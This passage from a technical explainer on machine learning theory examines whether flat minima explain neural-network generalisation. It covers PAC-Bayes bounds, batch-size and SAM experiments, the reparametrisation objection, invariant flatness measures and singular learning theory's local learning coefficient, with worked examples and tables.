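| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.64 |

At the lower noise level, the two networks have almost the same guarantee. The higher level helps the flatter network far more, because the extra noise raises its training loss only slightly. With a trace of 100, the total would exceed 1 for every $\sigma$ under the same approximation, so the bound would be useless. We can try several values of $\sigma$ if we list them in advance, and ten values would add only $\ln 10\approx2.3$ to the numerator.

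As Neyshabur and colleagues point out, sharpness controls only one of the two terms. If the squared weights in the example added up to 100,000 instead of 1,000, the penalty at $\sigma=0.5$ would be 1.41, however flat the minimum. They also found that networks trained on random labels needed larger weights than those trained on true labels to reach the same expected sharpness. More recently, Cheng and colleagues found that sharpness and complexity together accounted well for generalisation in most of their settings, but no pair of measures worked well for a WideResNet (a type of image network) trained without batch normalisation.

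A low value of the bound guarantees low average error for the noisy network on data from the same source, but a high value does not imply high error, since the bound may be loose. Foret and colleagues extend the guarantee to the network without noise by assuming that adding noise does not improve performance on new data. They expect this to hold for a fully trained network but not for every setting of the weights.

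The bound depends only on the training loss, its tolerance to noise, the size of the weights and the number of examples, so it gives no information about how a network computes its outputs. Two networks that match on all four get the same guarantee, even if one smooths between its training examples and the other runs an algorithm. The bound makes it plausible that flatness helps generalisation, at least when the weights are small, but it gives no reason to think that generalisation requires structured computation.

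### A slightly shifted landscape

Another argument for flatness compares the training loss with the loss on new data, as two landscapes over the same weights. Since both kinds of data come from the same source, the landscapes should be similar. Keskar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a sketch in which the second landscape is a slightly shifted copy of the first. If the shift is $s$ along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the trained weights end up a distance $s$ from the new minimum, and the loss rises by

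$$\tfrac12\lambda s^2.$$

The same shift therefore does more damage at a sharper minimum.

This argument assumes that the shift is small, preserves the shape of the landscape, and is about as large at sharp minima as at flat ones. The last assumption fails in the two-weight network $f(x)=uvx$, whose training minima satisfy $uv=1$. If the correct answer for input 1 is 1.1 on new data, the minima move to $uv=1.1$. The nearest new minimum is about 0.01 away from $(10,0.1)$ and about 0.07 away from $(1,1)$. The curvature is 50 times as large at the first point, but the squared distance is 50 times smaller, so the loss on new data is 0.005 at both. Examples like this are the basis for the objection that flatness depends on how the weights are written.

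In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, an earlier account of their method, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber state two related assumptions. The first is that every minimum of the training error lies close to weights that would be highly probable given the full data. The second is that the peaks of this probability are not sharp, so the full data do not require exact values for all the weights.

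The shift can also be large. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. All three networks had low loss on the 1% sample, but only the network trained on the full set had low loss on the full set. In the landscape of the small sample, networks trained on more data had smaller basins but generalised better. The sketch of a slightly shifted landscape therefore fits poorly when the training sample is small.

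Fan and colleagues also describe an argument based on the boundaries between classes. A small change to the weights moves these boundaries, but at a flat minimum the training examples remain correctly classified, which suggests that the boundaries lie some distance away from them. New inputs close to a training example should then get the same label as that example. This would explain generalisation to inputs near the training examples, even if the network had learned no algorithm.

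### Small and large batches

In 2016, Keskar and colleagues tested the connection between flatness and generalisation in larger networks, starting from a practical problem. Large batches are easier to divide among many processors, but practitioners had noticed that networks trained with them did worse on new data.

Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on image and speech data, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training set. They used the Adam optimiser, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, and trained until the loss stopped improving, repeating each experiment from five random starting points. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in the training loss that they could find by moving each weight $w_i$ by at most $0.001(|w_i|+1)$, as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

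| Network | Dataset | Test accuracy, small / large batch | Sharpness, small / large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 98.03% / 97.81% | 1.23 / 205.14 |
| Fully connected | TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% / 59.45% | 1.39 / 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 80.04% / 77.26% | 28.58 / 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 89.24% / 87.26% | 8.68 / 925.32 |
| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 49.58% / 46.45% | 29.85 / 258.75 |
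| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 63.08% / 57.81% | 12.83 / 421.84 |

Training with large batches led to sharper minima and lower test accuracy in all six cases, although training accuracy was always above 98%. But a larger increase in sharpness did not reliably come with a larger drop in test accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness was more than 160 times as high with large batches, but accuracy was only 0.2 percentage points lower. For the shallow network on CIFAR-100, sharpness was 9 times as high and accuracy was 3.1 percentage points lower.

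Keskar and colleagues attributed the difference to noise, in line with the standard account. To test this, they trained with small batches for 100 epochs (passes through the data), saved the weights after each one, and started large-batch training from each saved set. Large-batch training from the earliest weights still led to sharp minima and poor accuracy, but training from later weights led to flatter minima and better accuracy. This fits the idea that small batches find a flat region and large batches can then stay in it. It would also fit some other lasting benefit of small batches.

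Some of their other results count against a simple causal link, because networks improved on new data without becoming flatter by the paper's measure. Keskar and colleagues tried a method that makes several updates on each large batch, with a penalty for moving far from the weights at the start of that batch. On MNIST, it raised large-batch accuracy to 98.12%, slightly above the small-batch result, but sharpness remained at about 232. On the speech data, accuracy rose from 59.45% to 61.94% while sharpness tripled to about 928.

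Large batches also give fewer updates per epoch. With 50,000 examples, one epoch gives 196 updates with batches of 256 but only 10 with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) highlighted Keskar and colleagues' observation that small-batch training also moved the weights farther from their starting point. According to *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later experiments traced the accuracy gap to the number of updates and eliminated it by adjusting that number. This weakens the case that large batches generalise worse because they lack noise, but it does not settle whether flatter minima generalise better.

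### Training for flatness directly

Batch size changes several things at once. In 2020, Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which changes the training objective to favour flatness. Their starting point was a version of the PAC-Bayes bound that replaces the average loss under noise with the worst loss within a distance $\rho$:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)\le\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}L(\theta+\epsilon)+h\!\left(\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\rho^2}\right),$$

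where $h$ is an increasing function. SAM minimises the first term and replaces the second with an ordinary penalty on the squared weights.

The bound motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works. Its second term is about 16 for a network with a million weights, 50,000 examples, squared weights that sum to 1,000 and $\rho=0.05$, the default that Foret and colleagues recommend. The loss is between 0 and 1, so a bound this large does not constrain it.

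Finding the worst nearby point exactly would be expensive, so SAM estimates it from the slope. Each update has two steps:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ on a batch and move the weights uphill by a distance $\rho$, to $\theta+\rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert$.
2. Compute the gradient at this displaced point, return to the original weights $\theta$, and use the new gradient to take a normal step downhill.

The two-weight network shows why SAM's objective favours flat minima. The points $(10,0.11)$ and $(1,1.1)$ both have a loss of 0.005. After an uphill move of 0.05, the loss is 0.18 at the first point but only 0.015 at the second, so the objective strongly favours the second, flatter point.

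SAM can also move the weights towards flatter minima as they cross the valley. At $(10,0.11)$, the displaced gradient lowers $u$ by $0.096\eta$. On the other side of the valley, at $(10,0.09)$, it raises $u$ by only $0.024\eta$. Together, these steps reduce $u$ and move the weights towards the flat minimum at $(1,1)$. The ordinary gradient would lower $u$ by $0.011\eta$ at the first point and raise it by $0.009\eta$ at the second, so the net movement would be much smaller.

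Because SAM computes two gradients per update, Foret and colleagues also ran ordinary SGD for twice as many epochs and reported the better of its two results. SAM still had lower test error in every comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The table gives some of the results.

| Network | Dataset | Error with SGD | Error with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
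| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop | CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22.3% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.4% |

The gains were much larger when some training labels were wrong. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels randomly changed, accuracy on a correctly labelled test set was 68.8% with SGD and 93.4% with SAM. SAM also found flatter minima. In one WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 24 with SGD and 1 with SAM.

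These results are stronger evidence than the batch-size experiments, because Foret and colleagues designed SAM to reduce sharpness and it improved generalisation across many networks. But SAM also changes training in other ways, and some details do not fit the theory well. Foret and colleagues split each batch among several processors and computed a separate uphill direction on each. Networks tended to generalise better when each direction came from fewer examples, although the theorem concerns the loss over the whole training set. SAM also leaves out part of the gradient of its objective to save computation. When Foret and colleagues restored that part in an initial experiment, test error rose, and they could not explain why.

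## The objection that flatness depends on how the weights are written

A network's performance on new data depends only on the function it computes. If we change the weights without changing any output, the test error stays the same, but the flatness can change greatly, as it did along the curve $uv=1$ in the two-weight network. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a general objection. If one function can have almost any level of sharpness, sharpness cannot by itself explain how well that function generalises.

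### Rescaling a ReLU network

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$ too. Now take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{relu}(W_1x)$, multiply every weight in the first layer by $\alpha$ and divide every weight in the second by $\alpha$. The output becomes

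$$\tfrac1\alpha W_2\,\mathrm{relu}(\alpha W_1x)=W_2\,\mathrm{relu}(W_1x),$$

which is the same as before for every input.

The Hessian does change. The first-layer weights are now $\alpha$ times as large, so a step of a given length changes them by a smaller proportion, and the curvature in that layer falls by a factor of $\alpha^2$. In the second layer it rises by the same factor. If $H_{11}$ and $H_{22}$ are the parts of the original Hessian that belong to each layer, and $H_{12}$ and $H_{21}$ link the two, the new Hessian is

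$$H_\alpha=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha^{-2}H_{11}&H_{12}\\H_{21}&\alpha^2H_{22}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose that the first layer originally contributes 3 to the trace and the second contributes 5. The same function can then have any of these traces:

| $\alpha$ | First layer | Second layer | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 0.05 | 300.05 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 1.25 | 13.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 20 | 20.75 |
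| 10 | 0.03 | 500 | 500.03 |

Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue as large as we like at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once.

The worst rise in loss within a radius has the same problem. If we shrink the first layer until its size is no more than the radius, a move of that length can set the layer to zero. The network then gives the same output for every input, so the worst loss within the radius is at least the loss from that constant output. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original definition, the size of the connected region with low loss, fails because rescaled copies of a solution extend without limit. The region therefore has infinite volume around every minimum, and its volume cannot be used to rank them.

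Rewriting the weights can also change flatness in networks without ReLU. If we store $s=w/10$ instead of a weight $w$, the loss $\tfrac12w^2$ becomes $50s^2$, and its curvature rises from 1 to 100. A more complicated rewriting can stretch the landscape around one minimum and squeeze it around another, reversing which of the two is flatter. Some standard methods rewrite the weights. Weight normalisation, for example, stores each group of weights as a length and a separate vector that gives only the direction. Making that vector longer flattens the loss around it and making it shorter sharpens the loss, but neither changes the function.

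### Two replies

Rescaling shows that networks that generalise well can be sharp, but it does not show that networks that generalise badly can be flat. In the table, no value of $\alpha$ brings the trace below $2\sqrt{3\times5}\approx7.7$. So it could still be true that every sufficiently flat minimum generalises well, even though some sharp ones do too.

This reply does not work against arbitrary rewriting, which can make any minimum flat. Other evidence against it involves no rewriting. Wen, Li and Ma found two-layer ReLU networks for which some of the flattest solutions do not generalise (*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, 2023).

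The other reply is that training may never reach the rescaled points. Gradient descent can settle only where the largest eigenvalue is at most $2/\eta$, so a large enough rescaling produces a minimum where it would not settle. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one that ran the random-label experiment, tested this in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*. They trained a small network on 500 MNIST digits and rescaled it with $\alpha=5.9$ partway through. Its sharpness, by Keskar and colleagues' measure, jumped and then quickly fell as training continued. The steep slopes briefly made the network lose its perfect fit, but it soon returned to almost the same function.

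Sharpness may therefore still be informative if we compare only networks that come straight out of training. However, the same run shows that sharpness can change a lot without any artificial rescaling. The network first classified every training image correctly at epoch 140. After that, its answers on the training and test images stayed the same, but its sharpness kept falling because greater confidence still lowered the cross-entropy loss. We can compare the flatness of two such networks only if we know when each one stopped training.

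### Relative flatness

We could also redesign the measure so that rescaling has no effect on it. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, did this by combining the curvature with the size of the weights. Choose one layer, and let $w_s$ be the row of weights that lead into its unit $s$. Relative flatness is

$$\kappa=\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_{s,s'},$$

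where $\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle$ is the inner product of two rows and $H_{s,s'}$ holds the second derivatives with respect to the weights in them. Despite the name, a lower value means a flatter minimum. For a layer with a single weight, $\kappa$ is the squared weight times its curvature. Multiplying the weight by $\alpha$ divides the curvature by $\alpha^2$, so the product stays the same. In the two-weight network, $\kappa=u^2v^2=1$ everywhere on the curve, whichever layer we choose.

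Rescaling whole layers never changes $\kappa$, but rescaling individual neurons that feed into the chosen layer can change it. Petzka and colleagues therefore first normalise those neurons by how much their activity varies over the training set.

They also give a reason why this measure should matter for new data. Let $\phi$ be the features of an example, meaning the numbers that enter the chosen layer, and let $W$ be that layer's weights. For any matrix $A$,

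$$W(\phi+A\phi)=(W+WA)\phi.$$

Changing the features therefore has the same effect as changing the weights. If the loss barely rises when the weights change, it also barely rises for an example whose features differ slightly from those of a training example, as long as both have the same label. This gives two conditions for flatness to predict generalisation:

- The training examples must represent the data well, so that new examples have features close to theirs.
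- Labels must be locally constant, meaning that examples with similar features almost always have the same label.

When both hold, the generalisation gap is at most about $\delta^2\kappa/2m$, where $m$ is the number of features and $\delta$ is the relative size of the neighbourhoods around the training examples. If we don't assume that the particular training set is representative, the bound is much weaker. It shrinks with the number of examples $n$ only as $n^{-2/(4+m)}$, a factor that is still 0.78 for 50,000 examples and 84 features.

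Petzka and colleagues tested the second condition on artificial data with two classes. They generated 100 datasets at each of several distances between the classes. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap when the classes were further apart, and the correlation disappeared when labels were not locally constant. They then trained LeNet5, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with different starting weights, learning rates, batch sizes and optimisers. Across the 110 resulting minima, relative flatness correlated more strongly with the gap than the Hessian trace, the size of the weights or a PAC-Bayes measure did.

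The second condition limits what the theory can explain. In the addition table that wraps round like a clock, changing one number by 1 always changes the answer, so the labels are not locally constant in the inputs. They might be locally constant in the features of a network that has learned to add, but relative flatness would not explain how the network learned those features. Andriushchenko (2023) similarly found in a simple model that the right measure of sharpness depends heavily on the data.

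### Fisher-based sharpness

Ahmed and colleagues' measure is meant to withstand any smooth rewriting of the weights, not only rescaling. Ahmed and colleagues divide the curvature by the Fisher information matrix $G$, the sensitivity of the predictions to the weights:

$$S_R=\mathrm{tr}\,(G^{-1}H).$$

Storing $w/10$ instead of $w$ multiplies both the curvature and the sensitivity by 100, so their ratio does not change.

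Their proof that SGD favours minima with low $S_R$ makes four main assumptions: $G$ has an inverse near every minimum, every minimum has zero training loss, the batch noise is proportional to $G$, and barriers separate the minima. The first assumption excludes the case that Dinh and colleagues raised. Rescaling a ReLU network changes no prediction, so $G$ is zero in that direction and has no inverse.

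Leaving out the directions where $G$ is zero does not fully solve the problem. If the loss is half the squared error and we compute $G$ on the training inputs, then $G$ and $H$ are identical at a perfect fit. $S_R$ is then the number of directions in which the predictions change, so all minima with the same number of such directions get the same score, including every point on the curve $uv=1$. Ahmed and colleagues use cross-entropy, but a cross-entropy loss of exactly zero would make $G$ zero on the training data, which contradicts their first assumption.

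In their experiments, they avoid these problems by estimating only the diagonal of $G$ and adding a small constant to each entry. They report that the resulting measure tracks generalisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in ways that ordinary sharpness does not. They acknowledge that the estimate is only approximately invariant, so the experiments do not directly test the invariant quantity in their theorem.

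### When a practical substitute loses the invariance

Relative flatness has a similar gap between definition and practice. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examined a substitute that researchers have used for the last layer of a classifier because it is easier to compute. For one example with features $h$ and predicted probabilities $p$, the substitute is

$$\lVert W\rVert^2\,\lVert h\rVert^2\,(1-\lVert p\rVert^2).$$

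The substitute is never smaller than the exact relative flatness, but it is not invariant. A classifier gives each class a score and then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we can add the same vector to every row of $W$ without affecting any prediction. Suppose there are three classes and one feature, with weights 1, 0 and −1. Their squares add up to 2. If we add 10 to each weight, the squares add up to 302, so the substitute becomes 151 times as large even though the predictions are the same.

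Smaller shifts occur in ordinary practice. A common convention sets the weights of a reference class to zero, which doubles the substitute when averaged over the choice of class. Subtracting the average row from every row solves the problem and gives the lowest value of the substitute that any such shift can produce.

This affects experiments that penalise the substitute to test whether flatness causes generalisation. Opazo shows that the penalty can push two networks with identical predictions towards different functions. With three or more classes, changing the penalty's strength generally cannot correct this. In 45 paired tests of a single training step, large shifts made equivalent networks diverge under the original penalty but not under the corrected one.

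Opazo also found an error in a guarantee based on the same substitute. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) uses relative flatness to study how far an input can change before the loss rises by a given amount. Its guarantee treats the slope of the loss as zero for each example, but at a minimum only the average slope has to be zero. In Opazo's counterexample, three training examples share the input 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.00232, more than 210 times the rise the guarantee allows. The error concerns robustness, not test accuracy, but it shows that a valid upper bound on curvature may not be enough for how researchers use it.

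### The probability of a function

Zhang and colleagues proposed replacing flatness with a property of the function itself. This property is $P(f)$, the probability that the network computes the function $f$ when all its weights are drawn at random, as at the start of training. It equals the share of weight space that gives $f$, weighted by how likely training is to start there. The idea builds on *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018).

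Flatness measures how wide the region is around one point, while $P(f)$ adds up all the regions that give the same function. Rescaling a network moves it to a different place in weight space but leaves $P(f)$ unchanged. A high $P(f)$ also comes with a guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate of a function that fits all $n$ training examples is at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/P(f))+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

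With 500 examples and 95% confidence, a function with probability $10^{-20}$ has an error rate of at most 9.8%, while one with probability $10^{-100}$ has an error rate of at most 47%. This is the argument from short descriptions again, because a code can give shorter descriptions to more probable functions.

Zhang and colleagues first compared $P(f)$ with flatness on functions that take seven binary digits and return one. There are $2^{128}$ such functions, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$. If they were all equally likely, $10^8$ random draws would almost certainly not produce any function twice, but some functions came up repeatedly. Among the 1,000 functions that SGD found most often, those with higher $P(f)$ tended to be at flatter minima. Most of these functions gave the same answer for nearly every input.

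They then studied generalisation on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added varying numbers of wrongly labelled images to the training set and trained each network until it fitted every image, which produced networks with different test accuracies. They estimated $P(f)$ using an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. With plain SGD, test error correlated closely with $\log P(f)$ and much less closely with flatness. Switching to Adam or Entropy-SGD, a method designed to seek flat regions, could destroy the correlation with flatness, but the correlation with $\log P(f)$ remained. In ResNet-50, a larger network, switching to Adam weakened the correlation with flatness less.

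This is good evidence that $P(f)$ is the more reliable predictor in these conditions, but weak evidence about what causes generalisation. Adding wrong labels forces the network to learn a more irregular function and also makes it less accurate. This could produce a strong correlation between $P(f)$ and accuracy even if differences in $P(f)$ had no effect among networks trained on correct labels.

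A more direct test is to compare trained networks with random ones that fit the same data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, did this for networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1. They used a sampling method from physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. From this they got the typical test accuracy of all the settings that fit the training set, and compared it with the test accuracy of networks trained by gradient-based methods. They tested three architectures on training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. Trained networks generally had higher test accuracy than randomly sampled ones, but the difference tended to shrink as the training set grew.

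The result suggests that the training algorithm matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase. But 600 images is a small training set. Pakman and colleagues also criticise volume as a basic explanation. If good solutions fill most of the space, random sampling will find them, but this doesn't explain why they fill it. Whether a solution is good also depends on the new data, which the training set does not determine. Pakman and colleagues prefer to start from the bias towards simple functions, which we can define without referring to the test set.

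### Weakness

In *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, Bennett (2026) takes the objection further. Rewriting the weights can make any minimum a hundred times sharper without changing a prediction, so Bennett argues that the geometry of weight space "cannot be the cause of anything". Bennett argues that the real cause of generalisation is weakness, the volume of possible completions compatible with what the network has learned.

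*Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) uses a formal version of this idea, in which the weakness of a statement is the size of its extension, roughly the number of fuller statements compatible with it. For example, four strings of three binary digits start with 1, but only two of them also end with 0, so the rule "starts with 1" is weaker than "starts with 1 and ends with 0". Both rules can fit the same data. Bennett proves that choosing the weakest option gives the best worst-case result if future demands are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

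To test this, Bennett compared 100 networks with the same architecture and training. On MNIST, generalisation had a correlation of 0.374 with weakness ($p=0.00012$) and −0.226 with sharpness, but no detectable relationship with simplicity ($p=0.848$). On Fashion-MNIST, the correlation with weakness was 0.384 ($p=0.00008$), and simplicity was also somewhat predictive of generalisation.

These networks did not differ in how many wrong labels they had learned, so the experiment avoids the main problem with Zhang and colleagues' experiment. But the correlation of 0.374 for weakness accounts for only about 14% of the variation. The negative correlation for sharpness is also what the standard account predicts, if a higher score means a sharper network. With 100 networks, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.19 to 0.53 for weakness and, ignoring the sign, 0.03 to 0.40 for sharpness. These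 intervals overlap, so the experiment does not clearly show that weakness is the better predictor, nor does it show that flatness is irrelevant.

Bennett also found that the effect of batch size on MNIST accuracy fell from 1.6% with 2,000 training examples to 0.02% with 60,000, and argues that something whose predictive power depends on the amount of data cannot be a cause. This does not follow, because the PAC-Bayes penalty shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, so if flatness helps, it should help less as data increase. The same would be true of any built-in preference among solutions, because more data leave fewer solutions to choose between.

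Unlike flatness, weakness and $P(f)$ do not depend on how we write the weights, but each still needs a choice of encoding. Weakness depends on the language in which we count completions, and $P(f)$ depends on the distribution from which we draw the weights.

### Can flatness still be a cause?

The invariance argument shows that, once a network's function is fixed, the sharpness of its weights makes no difference to test error. The same is true of the network's mechanism, but the mechanism can still affect generalisation by determining which function the network learns. For example, lookup and counting give the same answers if the training data contain the full addition table, but different answers for sums missing from the data. Flatness could also affect which function the network learns.

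Weight-space geometry can affect what training finds because training operates on weights, not directly on functions. In the two-weight network with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can settle at $(1,1)$ but not at $(10,0.1)$. Both points give the same function, but in a larger network different minima often give different functions, so a limit on sharpness can affect which function training finds. Rewriting the weights does not remove this effect, because it also changes the training algorithm. If we store $w/10$ instead of $w$, the curvature is 100 times as large, and each step of gradient descent moves $w$ 100 times as far. Bennett's claim that weight-space geometry cannot cause anything is therefore too strong.

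This shows that flatness can influence which function training selects, but doesn't explain why the selected functions generalise better. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) offers an explanation. Miyagawa treats all the weight settings connected by a symmetry, such as rescaling, as a single point, and measures the trace of the Hessian on the resulting smaller space. If a perfect fit is stable under SGD on this space, with learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$, the trace is at most $2B/\eta$. A low trace limits how quickly the network's output changes with its input, because the first layer multiplies the input by its weights, so a small change to the input has the same effect as a small change to those weights. The network should then also do well on new inputs that are close enough to the training inputs.

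Miyagawa checked the first step on a ReLU network with ten hidden units and 25 training examples. The limit on the trace held in all 11 combinations of learning rate and batch size that met the stability condition. The later steps depend on further assumptions, including that the smaller space captures the network's sensitivity to its first-layer weights. These steps would explain generalisation by the network's smoothness near the training examples, so the network would not need to learn an algorithm.

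The theory also describes a version of SGD on the smaller space, which can behave differently from ordinary SGD. In the two-weight network, the smaller space has one coordinate, $q=uv$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(q-1)^2$. If we measure distance by the change in $q$, the curvature at the solution is 1, whether the weights are $(1,1)$ or $(10,0.1)$. But ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 is stable only at $(1,1)$. A causal account therefore has to connect ordinary sharpness, which limits where training can settle, to an invariant measure that could be consistently related to test error.

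## The view that degeneracy matters more than curvature

Singular learning theory replaces curvature with the local learning coefficient, which stays the same when we reparametrise the network. The coefficient describes how fast the volume of weights with loss below a threshold shrinks as we lower the threshold. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for singular models, including neural networks, in which different weights can give the same function. Supporters of the theory argue that we can learn more from this coefficient than from curvature about which solutions learning favours and how well they generalise.

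### Why the usual volume formula fails

A flat minimum has more low-loss weight settings around it than a sharp one. Suppose a network has $d$ weights and the loss curves upwards in every direction at a minimum. The nearby settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum then form an ellipsoid with volume

$$V(\epsilon)\approx C_d\,\frac{(2\epsilon)^{d/2}}{\sqrt{\det H}},$$

where $C_d$ depends only on the number of weights and $\det H$ is the product of the curvatures.

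Many of a neural network's curvatures are zero, so the formula divides by zero. Adding a small constant to every curvature avoids this, but the estimated volume then depends on the constant. With curvatures of 1 and 0, adding 0.0001 instead of 0.01 makes the estimate ten times as large. Hoogland (2023), in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, objects to this fix because the flat directions carry information about the solution.

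Some flat directions, such as those from rescaling ReLU layers, exist almost everywhere in weight space, so they cannot distinguish one solution from another. Others exist only at some solutions. For example, if the weight leading out of a hidden unit is zero, the weights leading into that unit can take any value without affecting the output, so a unit with 100 incoming weights gives 100 flat directions. A solution that needs fewer units therefore has more flat directions.

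### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient by how the volume behaves as the allowed loss $\epsilon$ approaches zero:

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\ln\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, whereas in earlier formulas it was a curvature. The whole number $m$ is the multiplicity. When $m = 1$, the volume is proportional to $\epsilon^\lambda$. A smaller $\lambda$ means the volume shrinks more slowly as $\epsilon$ decreases, so more near-optimal weights remain.

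The simplest examples have one weight and a loss of $w^2$, $w^4$ or $w^6$. The loss $w^{2k}$ is at most $\epsilon$ when $w$ lies within $\epsilon^{1/(2k)}$ of zero, so $\lambda=1/(2k)$.

| Loss | Curvature at 0 | Width where loss ≤ $10^{-6}$ | Width where loss ≤ $10^{-12}$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 2 | 0.002 | 0.000002 | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 0 | 0.063 | 0.002 | 1/4 |
| $w^6$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/6 |

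Both $w^4$ and $w^6$ have zero curvature at the minimum, so the Hessian is the same for both, but the region within the stricter tolerance is ten times as wide for $w^6$. The losses $w^2$ and $100w^2$ have very different curvatures but the same $\lambda$. The region for $100w^2$ is a tenth as wide at every tolerance, which changes only the constant $c$.

With several weights, each independent direction in which the loss is quadratic adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, and each completely flat direction adds nothing. If a network has ten weights and its loss is a sum of eight squares, $\lambda=4$. If the loss is quadratic in all $d$ directions, $\lambda=d/2$. So $2\lambda$ acts as an effective number of weights, though it need not be a whole number. For $w_1^2w_2^4$, one of Lau and colleagues' examples, $\lambda$ is 1/4 at the origin, so $2\lambda$ is 1/2.

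Lau and colleagues proved that no smooth, reversible rewriting of the weights changes $\lambda$. In the two-weight network with loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, $\lambda$ is 1/2 at every minimum, including $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$. At least in this example, $\lambda$ therefore avoids the problem of assigning different scores to the same function, but it also cannot measure the drift towards $(1,1)$ that label noise causes.

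The coefficient also refines Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument about short descriptions. When the allowed loss is already small, halving it means that specifying the weights takes about $\lambda$ more bits. This is half a bit for the loss $w^2$ and a sixth of a bit for $w^6$.

The examples with powers of $w$ come from a reply to a sceptical online post, *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*. The post splits the Hessian into parts, of which only one remains for squared error at a perfect fit. That part is built entirely from the Jacobian, the matrix that records how each output changes with each weight. The post argues that the Jacobian is closely tied to generalisation, so there is little reason to study the breadth of the basin separately. In a linear network, for instance, the Jacobian contains just the inputs.

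The reply defends the intuition about broad basins but argues that second derivatives are the wrong way to measure them in singular models. It is right about $w^4$ and $w^6$, but it only partly answers the post, because $\lambda$, like the Hessian trace, reduces a neighbourhood to one number, while the Jacobian shows which outputs change when a weight changes.

### Watanabe's free-energy formula

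Bayesian learning starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every weight setting before any data arrive. After $n$ examples, the posterior probability of each setting is proportional to its prior probability times $e^{-nL(\theta)}$, where $L$ is the average negative log-likelihood, such as cross-entropy. Integrating this product over a region of weight space and taking the negative logarithm gives the region's free energy $F$, so regions with lower free energy are more probable.

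The volume rule gives an approximate formula for $F$. If the best setting in a region is $\theta^*$, settings with a loss much more than $1/n$ above $L(\theta^*)$ contribute almost nothing. The region's total is therefore roughly $e^{-nL(\theta^*)}$ times the volume $V(1/n)$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

$$F\approx nL(\theta^*)+\lambda\ln n.$$

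*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) gives a fuller version that adds $-(m-1)\ln\ln n$ and terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows.

With $n=10{,}000$, $\ln n$ is about 9.21, so lowering $\lambda$ by 1 has the same effect as lowering the average loss by 0.00092. Either change makes a region about 10,000 times more probable. If two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with lower $\lambda$ is more probable. Otherwise, which one is more probable depends on the amount of data. Suppose an accurate solution has a loss of 0.010 and $\lambda=50$, and a simpler one has a loss of 0.012 and $\lambda=40$.

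| Examples | Free energy, accurate solution | Free energy, simpler solution | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 355 | 288 | Simpler |
| 10,000 | 561 | 488 | Simpler |
| 100,000 | 1,576 | 1,661 | Accurate |

The preference switches at about 54,500 examples. Singular learning theorists call such a switch a phase transition.

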